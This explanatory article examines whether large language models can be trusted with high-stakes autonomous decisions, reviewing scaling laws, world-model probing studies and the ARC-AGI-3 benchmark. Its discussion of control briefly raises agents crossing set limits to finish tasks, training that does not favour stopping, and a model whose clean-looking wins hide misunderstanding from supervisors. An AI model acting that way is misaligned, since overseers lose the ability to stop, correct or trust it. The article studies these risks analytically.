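# Can scaled language models be trusted to make high-stakes decisions on their own?

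## The dispute and its terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. LLMs such as ChatGPT and Claude reached the public as assistants that answered a person's questions and left the person to decide what to do with the answers. Developers now also run them as agents that search files, run code and send messages for hours without anyone approving each step. The dispute is over whether this autonomy can extend to decisions with grave consequences. One side expects larger models and more training to produce good enough judgment for such decisions, in systems that people can still control. The other side holds that the present design lacks something such judgment needs, and that larger models and more training will not supply it.

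Both sides often argue about a related question, whether scaling leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. The two questions can have different answers. A system well short of AGI might be safe to leave in charge of one narrow decision, while people might be unable to stop a more capable one in time, even if it outperforms most experts.

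### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text, which software splits into tokens (words or fragments of words). Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make that token slightly more probable. This repeats across a trillion tokens or more. The procedure doesn't directly reward truth or good consequences, but predicting text well can take more than grammar. For example, the last line of a proof is easier to predict for a system that has somehow kept track of the proof.

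This stage, pre-training, produces a network that continues text, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers then use instruction tuning, which trains the network further on requests paired with good responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) describes the cost of employing thousands of human evaluators as a major bottleneck. Automatic scoring is cheap wherever software can check the answer, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests. This kind of training led to reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out intermediate steps before they answer.

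*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, dates the arrival of reasoning models to late 2024 and says that reinforcement learning made models benefit more from extra computation at the time of use. "Scaling" can therefore mean using more computation for pre-training, for later training, or for running the finished model longer.

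An agent is one of these models inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request, such as to open a file, and the harness carries it out, appends the result to the text and sends everything back. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or something stops it. The model's parameters normally stay fixed throughout, because updating them in use often causes what Goemans and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, where learning a new task damages skill at old ones. What an agent learns while working is therefore stored in its running text and saved notes.

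### What the scaling law predicts

Much of the confidence in scale goes back to measurements of pre-training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results to a formula that now carries the name of their test model, Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

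L is the loss, an average penalty per token that is larger when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would incur, because text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from a network of finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from a finite amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E, A, B, α and β from their training runs. Each doubling of N multiplies A/N^α by the same factor, 2^(−α), so each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before.

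Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so under a fixed computing budget, a bigger network must be trained on less text. Minimizing L under that constraint gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). The fitted exponents were 0.46 and 0.54, so a developer with more computation should increase network size and text by roughly the same factor. Earlier work had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text for a tenfold increase in budget. To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with the same budget as an existing model, Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla performed better across a large range of tasks.

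The formula is now partly outdated. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule of thumb drawn from it, about 20 tokens per parameter, is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models for much longer because they cost less to run. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula's forecasts and found that they got worse the further they extrapolated to larger amounts of computation.

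A more basic limit is that the formula predicts loss, which is an average over all kinds of text. A model that writes 50 mg where the safe dose is 5 mg may be wrong by a single token, which hardly changes the average. An agent's own actions also take it into situations that no training text describes, and the formula doesn't account for those. Chinchilla's lower loss did come with better test results, so the law has some bearing on judgment, but showing that a model with low loss makes sound decisions requires separate evidence.

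### What a trustworthy decision would require

A decision is high-stakes if errors would be serious and hard to detect or reverse in time. Autonomy means acting without step-by-step approval. It comes in degrees, since a person may approve every action, only the irreversible ones, or none.

For the meaning of control, a good starting point is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 announcement of five principles for combat and non-combat uses alike. Under the principle named "Governable", systems must fulfill their intended functions and have "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". People must also be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A companion principle, "Reliable", asks for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within them. Together they give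 a workable sense of governable autonomy: a system acts without step-by-step approval but keeps to set limits, and people can detect, stop and correct its errors. An off switch is not enough for this. Somebody has to notice the fault before the damage is done, which in a high-stakes decision is exactly the hard part. (The department now keeps the announcement in a historical collection, so it is better evidence of what the word means than of current policy.)

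A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen next, including after its own actions. In a lecture at Brown University, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, emphasized the role of those actions. He described a model that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, then predicts the resulting state (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

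Intervention means setting a variable's value rather than just observing it. Records can mislead about the effects of an intervention. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, for example, hospital records will link the drug to death, and a system that only observes may wrongly predict that withholding it would save lives. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A system can be calibrated on average and still discriminate poorly, meaning that it does not reliably give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

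In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain why a safety engineer should care about a system's world model even if its behavior looks good. They write from the tradition of critical-systems engineering, in which developers must understand almost completely how a system works and how its design deals with each hazard. Testing cannot replace that understanding, they argue, because tests cover only a fraction of the situations a system may meet. Any system that acts must predict how the world will develop in order to select its actions, so it needs a model, either explicit or built into its control rules. A self-driving car builds its model as it drives, from cameras and other sensors. Engineers can add a conventionally built guard that checks every planned maneuver, but the guard does so by simulating the maneuver against the car's model, so it will approve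 a fatal maneuver if the model has missed a pedestrian.

One remedy is to add a separate safeguard that uses a much simpler model. Automatic emergency braking, for example, needs little more than radar and vehicle dynamics, and engineers can assure it for narrow conditions such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. It also causes false alarms, harsh stops and occasional rear-end collisions.

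On this account, LLMs are worse off than the car because they are "model-free", meaning that only statistical association connects their output to the situation. Bloomfield and Rushby are not quite consistent about this, since they allow that implicit models may emerge in training but then conclude that LLMs have "no world model at all". Their argument needs only the weaker and more easily defended claim that a model nobody can inspect gives no grounds for assurance, even if it exists and is usually right.

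### Two theses and a middle position

The case for scaling is strongest when it starts from past results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents the argument roughly as follows: the breadth of abilities that appear at scale suggests that current architectures, with enough data and suitable scaffolding (tools, document retrieval, written-out reasoning), are learning something general about intelligence. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

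Applied to judgment, the argument is that a world model, an understanding of causes and a sense of one's own uncertainty all help a system predict text and finish tasks, so enough training on text and tasks should produce them without anyone designing them in. A system that interprets instructions better should also be easier to direct. This last step looks the weakest, because skill at a task is different from readiness to stop, and training that rewards finished tasks does not obviously favor stopping.

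The opposing thesis is that language models need a different kind of training, not more of the same. Recorded text shows what happened and mostly leaves out what would have happened had someone acted differently. The embodied-AI chapter of the AAAI report argues that passive systems typically learn correlational models, while a system that acts in the world can test and revise causal ones. LeCun complained at Brown that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions, which he called a very bad and possibly dangerous way to act. If that is right, scaling makes plans more fluent and shifts errors to unfamiliar situations, where people are least able to spot them. The thesis has a weakness, because the same chapter grants that a body is not strictly necessary for causal learning, and an agent that runs a program and sees it fail is already acting on a computer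 and observing the result.

A middle view is that an LLM suffices as one component of a larger system. Another paper headed *Position* (2026), on agentic AI as a pathway to AGI, acknowledges that scaling is effective but predicts diminishing returns from any single model, and proposes agentic systems to get past this bottleneck. Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar view out of concern for safety. Since nobody can assure the LLM itself, they would have a separate verifier check its output, for example by trying to prove a generated program correct and returning a counterexample when the proof fails. This works where someone can specify what a correct answer is, which is often possible for a program but mostly not for a decision to send a patient home or to treat a radar signal as an attack. The middle view is therefore strongest in the cases where the question of trusting an LLM with high-stakes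 decisions is easiest to answer.

People on all sides use the word "architecture" loosely, and how far their views conflict depends on what they mean by it. It can mean the bare next-token predictor, a reasoning model, or a model with tools and memory. The claim that "the architecture cannot plan" may be true of a bare predictor, doubtful for a reasoning model, and false of an agent whose harness calls a planning program.

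Extra computation and tools can greatly change what a language model can do. Goemans and colleagues cite a small model, Qwen3-4B, that matched larger reasoning models once a new technique let it use more computation per answer. They also cite Big Sleep, Google DeepMind's combination of an LLM with a code browser and a debugger, as the first LLM agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. An agent may therefore succeed where the bare model fails, but its success does not show that the network contains a world model, because the harness may have supplied what the network lacks.

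### Who holds what

Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, wrote in early 2025 that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, had said AGI could arrive as early as 2026.

In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus maintains that scaling will not lead to AGI and that the field needs new architectures. According to Marcus, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, no longer believes in pure scaling either. The concession in the title is Altman's bet that someone will find an architecture as big an advance as the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. Someone can make that bet and still expect a great deal from the present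 design. LeCun regards the LLM approach as essentially a dead end and is developing an alternative at his company, AMI Labs.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow adoption wherever errors have serious consequences, and they want people to keep control through ordinary engineering and institutional means. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, fears capable agents with goals of their own and proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without acting. He opposes autonomy because he expects these capabilities to arrive, so the positions in this dispute do not fit on a single scale from optimism to scepticism.

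More than one side has a financial stake in this dispute. Fortune noted that predictions of early AGI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending on hardware and energy. LeCun's company has raised over $1 billion for its alternative.

The most cited measure of wider opinion is the survey in the AAAI report of March 2025. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% were mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research; about 20% were students. Respondents chose which themes to answer (slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning, and 31% those on embodied AI), so far fewer than 475 people may have answered the question about scaling. That question covered all current approaches, not only LLMs. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025,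 when reasoning models were only just appearing, so the figure is a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

Later evidence of opinion concerns other questions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher might want that either because scaling fails or because it works. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) described the latest edition of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI in the same month. The view in that edition that scaling is hitting limits is the study's judgment rather than a poll result.

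Opinions about AGI, in any case, leave open whether to hand a particular system a particular decision. That depends on properties that can come apart, since a system might forecast well and ignore its instructions, or keep to its instructions and be confidently wrong. Four questions separate them, with "know" as shorthand for something that tests of behavior can measure:

1. Does the system predict the world, including situations unlike those in its training?
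2. Does it know what its acts will cause, as opposed to what usually accompanies them?
3. Does it know when it may be wrong, early enough to hold back or ask?
4. Does it keep to its limits, even when crossing them would help it finish the task?

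## World models inside transformers: Othello, taxi routes and planetary orbits

Researchers can directly test the claim that a language model has no world model at all. They train a transformer only on sequences from a small, fully known world, then check whether it has learned that world or only patterns in the sequences. The best-known experiments of this kind used a board game, a street map and simulated planets. They date from 2022 to 2025 and used networks with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so they don't measure current systems. They are still useful because the researchers knew the true world and could see exactly where a network departed from it.

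### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Each move was a token standing for one of 60 squares (the four center squares start full). The training data did not include the rules, a picture of the board or any indication that the squares form a grid. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, another on about 140,000 championship games.

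On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization doesn't explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues also trained a network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and it still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

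To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used probes. Each layer of a transformer turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate classifier that learns to predict something already known from those numbers, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. If the probe is accurate on new games, the activations contain that information. Probes that could only take weighted sums of the activations got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Slightly more complex probes, with one hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

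A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's activations. They chose a square and changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc there, then let the network finish its computation. Its predictions changed to fit the edited board. Judged against that board, they averaged 0.12 errors per position (legal moves missed plus illegal moves predicted), compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59). The network can't have learned what to play on such boards from examples of them, so this is good evidence that it computes its moves from something like a board.

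*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the board was easier to read from the network than it had seemed. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, and a simple weighted sum of the network's activations recovers this correctly for up to 99.6% of squares. The board was also easier to edit, because adding a single vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc.

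They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often arrived at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to find them. Editing the board inside the network still changed its moves in these positions, so the network apparently uses shortcuts alongside the board.

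Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using a method that needs no labeled boards. The finding therefore extends beyond one small network, and it shows that next-token training can produce more than surface correlations. But a board layout is only a state, and a world model must also predict how actions change that state, including in positions that are rare in the training data.

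### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A network can pass the usual tests even if its world model is very poor. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full. The program would therefore score almost perfectly on a test that checks only whether the next move is legal.

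Their better test applies to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It rests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, by which two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. For example, a driver who goes north and then east may reach the same corner as one who goes east and then north, and both can then take the same routes. If two histories lead to different states, some continuation is possible after only one of them, but it may take many steps for the difference to appear.

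Vafa and colleagues turned this into two measurements. The same-state test takes two histories that end in the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinct-state test takes two histories that end in different states and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are allowed after one but not the other.

The researchers tested this on New York taxi rides. The city's records give only where each ride began and ended, so the researchers computed the routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One training set contained 2.9 million shortest routes, another 31 million routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third 91 million random walks through the streets. Each sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. Transformers trained on these sets then had to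 give directions between pairs of intersections that had not appeared together in training.

Between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid, and 97% of those from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest. Almost every next turn was legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. By the standards of the Othello work, these networks had learned the map.

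The same-state test gave a very different result. Vafa and colleagues then forced the model to take detours. At each turn, there was a set probability that they would replace the model's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached.

| Training routes | Same-state score (1 is perfect) | Distinct-state recall (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
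|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest in traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The researchers also reconstructed the street map that each model's routes implied. Their procedure kept to real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route made no sense otherwise. The reconstructed maps had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When the researchers added errors to correct routes at the models' error rate, the reconstructed map came out much closer to Manhattan, so random slips don't explain the distortions.

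The collapse under detours did not occur in every model, though people often cite it as a finding about transformers in general. The model trained on random walks, in the last row of the table, coped with a forced turn at every second step, although its reconstructed map was also incoherent. An incoherent map therefore does not always mean fragile behavior. Coping with detours seems to depend on whether the training data included the kinds of place where a detour leaves a driver. The quantity of data is a less likely explanation, since the model trained on simulated traffic had ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model and did no better.

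The same-state score also depends on the cutoff for counting a turn as allowed. Vafa and colleagues required the model to give the turn a probability of at least 1%. When they lowered the cutoff to 0.01%, the random-walk model's score rose from about 0.5 to 0.79, and the model still distinguished different states almost perfectly. The models trained on shortest routes did badly on at least one of the two tests at every cutoff. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) addresses this weakness with a test that needs no sensitive cutoff and searches for sequences on which the model fails.

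Othello-GPT shows the same dependence on data. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on the same-state test and kept playing legally however often the researchers replaced its moves. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, and only 66% of its games stayed legal when 1% of its moves were replaced, falling to 5% when 10% were replaced. It was also trained on far fewer games, so this comparison separates the effects of variety and quantity less clearly than the taxi data does.

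This matters for high-stakes decisions because records of expert work are more like championship games than random ones. Competent people mostly avoid bad situations, so the records contain few examples of how to get out of the kind of situation an agent is in after it makes a mistake.

### Planetary orbits

Kepler described the paths of the planets precisely in the early 17th century, but his geometry could not explain them or answer questions about anything else. Newton's laws explained the paths and could also be used to answer other questions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on orbits learns only to describe the paths, as Kepler did, or also learns Newton's laws.

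The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, whose positions were recorded at regular intervals. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Even a hundred steps ahead, their squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

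Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network could learn to predict forces. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A system that predicted orbits using masses and distances should need few examples to learn forces. The researchers fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on the true forces for 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They repeated this with 10,000 simulated solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to identify the force law implied by the network's predictions. They got a different formula from each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one mass and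 not on distance. When they applied the same search to the predictions of a simple comparison program that was given the true masses and distances, they recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison slightly favors the simple program, because the transformer had to work out the masses from the motion. But Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two true forces from each test orbit, which fixes the effect of the masses and leaves only the effect of distance to learn.

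A broader test gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned the network separately on 100 small datasets, each built from a simple function of the true masses, positions and velocities, and had it predict the missing values. It often predicted similar values for orbits in very different states and different values for orbits in nearly the same state.

A probe shows what information is present in the activations, whereas fine-tuning shows what information the network uses when it learns a new task. The difference is clearest in Vafa and colleagues' Othello experiments. When they trained a network to output the whole board, many of its boards were wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The network had kept the information it needed for its original task, predicting moves, but was less accurate about the rest. Prior training still helped with other tasks.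 A transformer that had first learned to predict moves could tell which color had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the orbit result to how that model was trained rather than to a limit of transformers in general. In the original setup, each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins and every bin was a separate token, so the network had to learn that neighboring bins are close together in space. The paper identifies three missing general assumptions: that space is smooth, that predictions should be stable, and that the next position depends mainly on recent ones. With these built in, a transformer learned a Newtonian model, and how much history it could use determined which kind of model it learned.

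The result partly supports both sides, because no new architecture was necessary but more data alone had not been enough. The researchers also knew the correct law, so they could tell when they had found it, whereas a developer who trains a model on hospital records has no such law to compare the model with.

### What the theorem on general agents guarantees

The experiments show that a model can perform well on one task without a good world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent needs a good world model to perform well on a wide enough range of tasks.

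Their theorem concerns an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads to a next state with some fixed probability P. The agent can see the full state, and every state can be reached from every other. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect. It only has to succeed at every such goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how this agent acts on different goals can then work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

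|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof shows how to estimate probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an action leads to some outcome with unknown probability, and the agent can meet its goal in either of two ways: the outcome happens at most 30 times in 100 tries, or it happens more than 30 times. The agent has to commit to one of these at the start, and a competent agent commits to the likelier one. Repeating the test with thresholds of 31, 32 and so on shows where the agent's choice switches, and that threshold divided by 100 is roughly the probability. Because the proof uses only the agent's behavior, it applies to any architecture, including one that nobody designed to have a world model.

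The theorem is consistent with the taxi results. "Reach this destination" is a goal with a single step, and the theorem guarantees nothing for n = 1. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals concerning only the immediate next state without its behavior containing any information about the transition probabilities. The taxi models were excellent at a narrow set of goals and failed once detours widened it, as the theorem would lead one to expect of agents without an accurate map.

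The guarantee is weakest for rare events. For an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the formula allows an error of about 7 percentage points on an outcome with a 50% probability, and about 1.5 points on an outcome with a 1% probability. The second error is larger than the probability, so the agent's model may leave that outcome out. Reducing the error to 0.1 points would require competence at goals of about 22,000 steps, though the error shrinks faster for nearly perfect agents. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such agents need not learn low-probability transitions, but in medicine or defense a 1% chance of disaster may be the most important fact about an action.

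The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other. This condition is standard in this field, but it excludes anything irreversible, so the theorem as proved does not cover an environment in which a patient can die. The theorem also assumes that the rules never change and that the agent sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the result still holds when the agent sees only part of the state.

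The theorem also does not show that the agent uses its model to plan. Nor does it settle which of two things that change together causes the other, which a separate theorem on causal models addresses. Whether any LLM meets the first theorem's conditions is an empirical question. In an experiment by Richens and colleagues with 20 states and five actions, agents broke those conditions by failing completely at some goals, but the recovered model was still accurate on average.

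If the method could be scaled up, engineers could extract the model and check it, which would help address Bloomfield and Rushby's complaint that a model nobody can inspect gives no grounds for assurance. But a language agent has far more than 20 possible states, and high average accuracy gives little assurance if the errors are concentrated in the dangerous states.

### From small transformers to frontier LLMs

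The small networks learned one task from one kind of sequence and answered immediately, without written-out reasoning or tools. A frontier LLM has seen many descriptions of the same facts, including Newton's law in words, and an agent that needs a route can query a map. These differences may make similar gaps less likely in a frontier model, but any that remain would be harder to notice. Researchers could check the small networks against a complete list of states, and no such list exists for most of what a frontier model does.

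Both of Vafa's teams also tested their ideas on LLMs. In the 2024 study, the models solved puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 answered every fully specified puzzle correctly. For the same-state test, the researchers wrote two sets of clues that left the same seatings possible, then asked whether each of five further statements was consistent with each set. A model passed only if its answers for the two sets matched on all five statements. GPT-4 passed in only 21% of cases, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 110B, in 53%. If disagreements were independent, GPT-4's score would correspond to disagreement on roughly 27% of single statements, which is still a lot for a puzzle with six possible seatings.

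The 2025 study tested three reasoning models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the true force at ten of them, and had to fill in the force at the others. The prompt mentioned a two-body solar system but didn't say that the numbers were forces. Since the masses don't change within one system, recognizing the inverse-square pattern would have been enough to fill in every value. Most of the predictions were poor. The models' training text contains many statements of the inverse-square law, so they probably failed to recognize that it applied. The study used only one prompt and five solar systems, and developers have since replaced the models, so it is weak evidence about what an agent with a programming tool would do today.

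Studies from 2025 and 2026 use settings closer to how people use LLMs. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) compares the legal moves in the chess position a model predicts with those in the real position, so an error counts for more if it changes what can happen next. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) combines probes with a behavioral test on LLMs trained to write plans. The models see only valid plans in training, and the test checks whether they can tell when an action is impossible.

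*From Word to World* (2025) tests whether a learned world model is good enough to act on. For an autonomous system, this is more informative than whether a probe can find an Othello board inside the model. The paper trains LLMs of 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict how a text environment, such as a simulated web shop, will respond to an action. An agent chooses its actions in the predicted environment, and the researchers replay them in the real one. They then divide the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment.

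Some developers no longer expect world models to appear by themselves. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem of Richens and colleagues as proof that general agents need a world model, and argues that research on language agents has focused almost entirely on choosing actions and neglected predicting their results. It proposes training LLMs explicitly to predict those results. Richens and colleagues also see their theorem as a reason to build explicit world models into agents, as LeCun's proposed architecture does.

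An agent can also make up for a poor internal model by looking at the world again. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) tested language agents on long tasks in simulated environments and measured how accurate their picture of the environment was at the end. Accuracy was 0.306 when the agents checked at regular intervals and 0.371 when they checked the facts that were most critical, most uncertain or longest unverified. The targeted checks also exposed errors that the agents' own reports of uncertainty had missed, but more checking did not always lead to more completed tasks. Even the higher accuracy is low, and it came from environments where looking again is easy and harmless, whereas some high-stakes decisions give no chance to look again.

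## ARC-AGI-3: learning an unfamiliar game without instructions

The Othello and taxi networks each learned a single world from a huge number of recorded sequences. An agent at work may have to learn an unfamiliar one from a few dozen of its own actions. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games, tests whether AI systems can do that. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released the games in March 2026 along with a paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best language model at the time scored 0.5%. In September, a newer model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that let it keep more of its earlier reasoning.

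### One game from the player's side

A game opens on a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colors. Nobody tells the player the rules, what counts as winning or what the controls do. The controls vary by game and are drawn from five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. A person sees the grid as a picture. A model receives it as text, with a short prompt to play the game and win. The grid changes only when the player acts, so there is no time pressure.

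ARC Prize described several of the games in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one, code-named cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint or pours the paint out. A pattern is shown in the top left corner of the screen. The player has to discover what the keys do, then work out that the goal is to reproduce the pattern by turning the container the right way before using the paint.

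Winning a level leads to a harder one, which combines what the player has learned with something new. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and other agents. They also checked that random play would almost never get past any level after the first. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for a competition. ARC Prize keeps the last two groups private and designed them to be harder than the public games and different from them.

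### Scoring against human players

The score depends on how many actions a player needs to work out a game and finish it. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the level score is

S = (min(1.15, h/a))²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The 1.15 cap limits the gain from an exceptionally quick solution. A game's score is a weighted average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. This score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model finished. The final score is the average over all games. Only actions that reach the game count, so a model isn't penalized for thinking longer.

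To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It expects this to have little effect on scores, since finishing a level that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a model stopped on an early level also misses the later levels, which count for more.

ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco to play games they had never seen, with ten people trying each game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. This leaves out everyone who failed the level, so a perfect score means finishing every level in about as few actions as a typical person who finished it. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people finished each one. The average tester scored much lower than 100%. OpenAI estimated that score at 48% in *How enabling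 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

At release, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% according to the paper's April revision. In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a new record of 1.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%. On July 24, Anthropic's next model scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and on September 3 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. All these scores are for the 55 semi-private games, using the harness that ARC Prize now calls Standard.

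ARC Prize analyzed early failures in 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 0.5%. It used AI coding tools to compare each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings. Most often, the models noticed what an action did but failed to understand the game as a whole. In the game cd82, Opus had seen the container rotate by its fourth step and the paint pour by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan. The models also mistook new games for ones they knew, as when GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations to be the arcade game Breakout.

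A less obvious failure was winning a level without understanding it. In the game ka59, Opus beat the first level in 37 actions under the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus clicked on the targets instead and never recovered. Anyone supervising Opus by its results would have seen a clean win on the first level and had no reason to step in.

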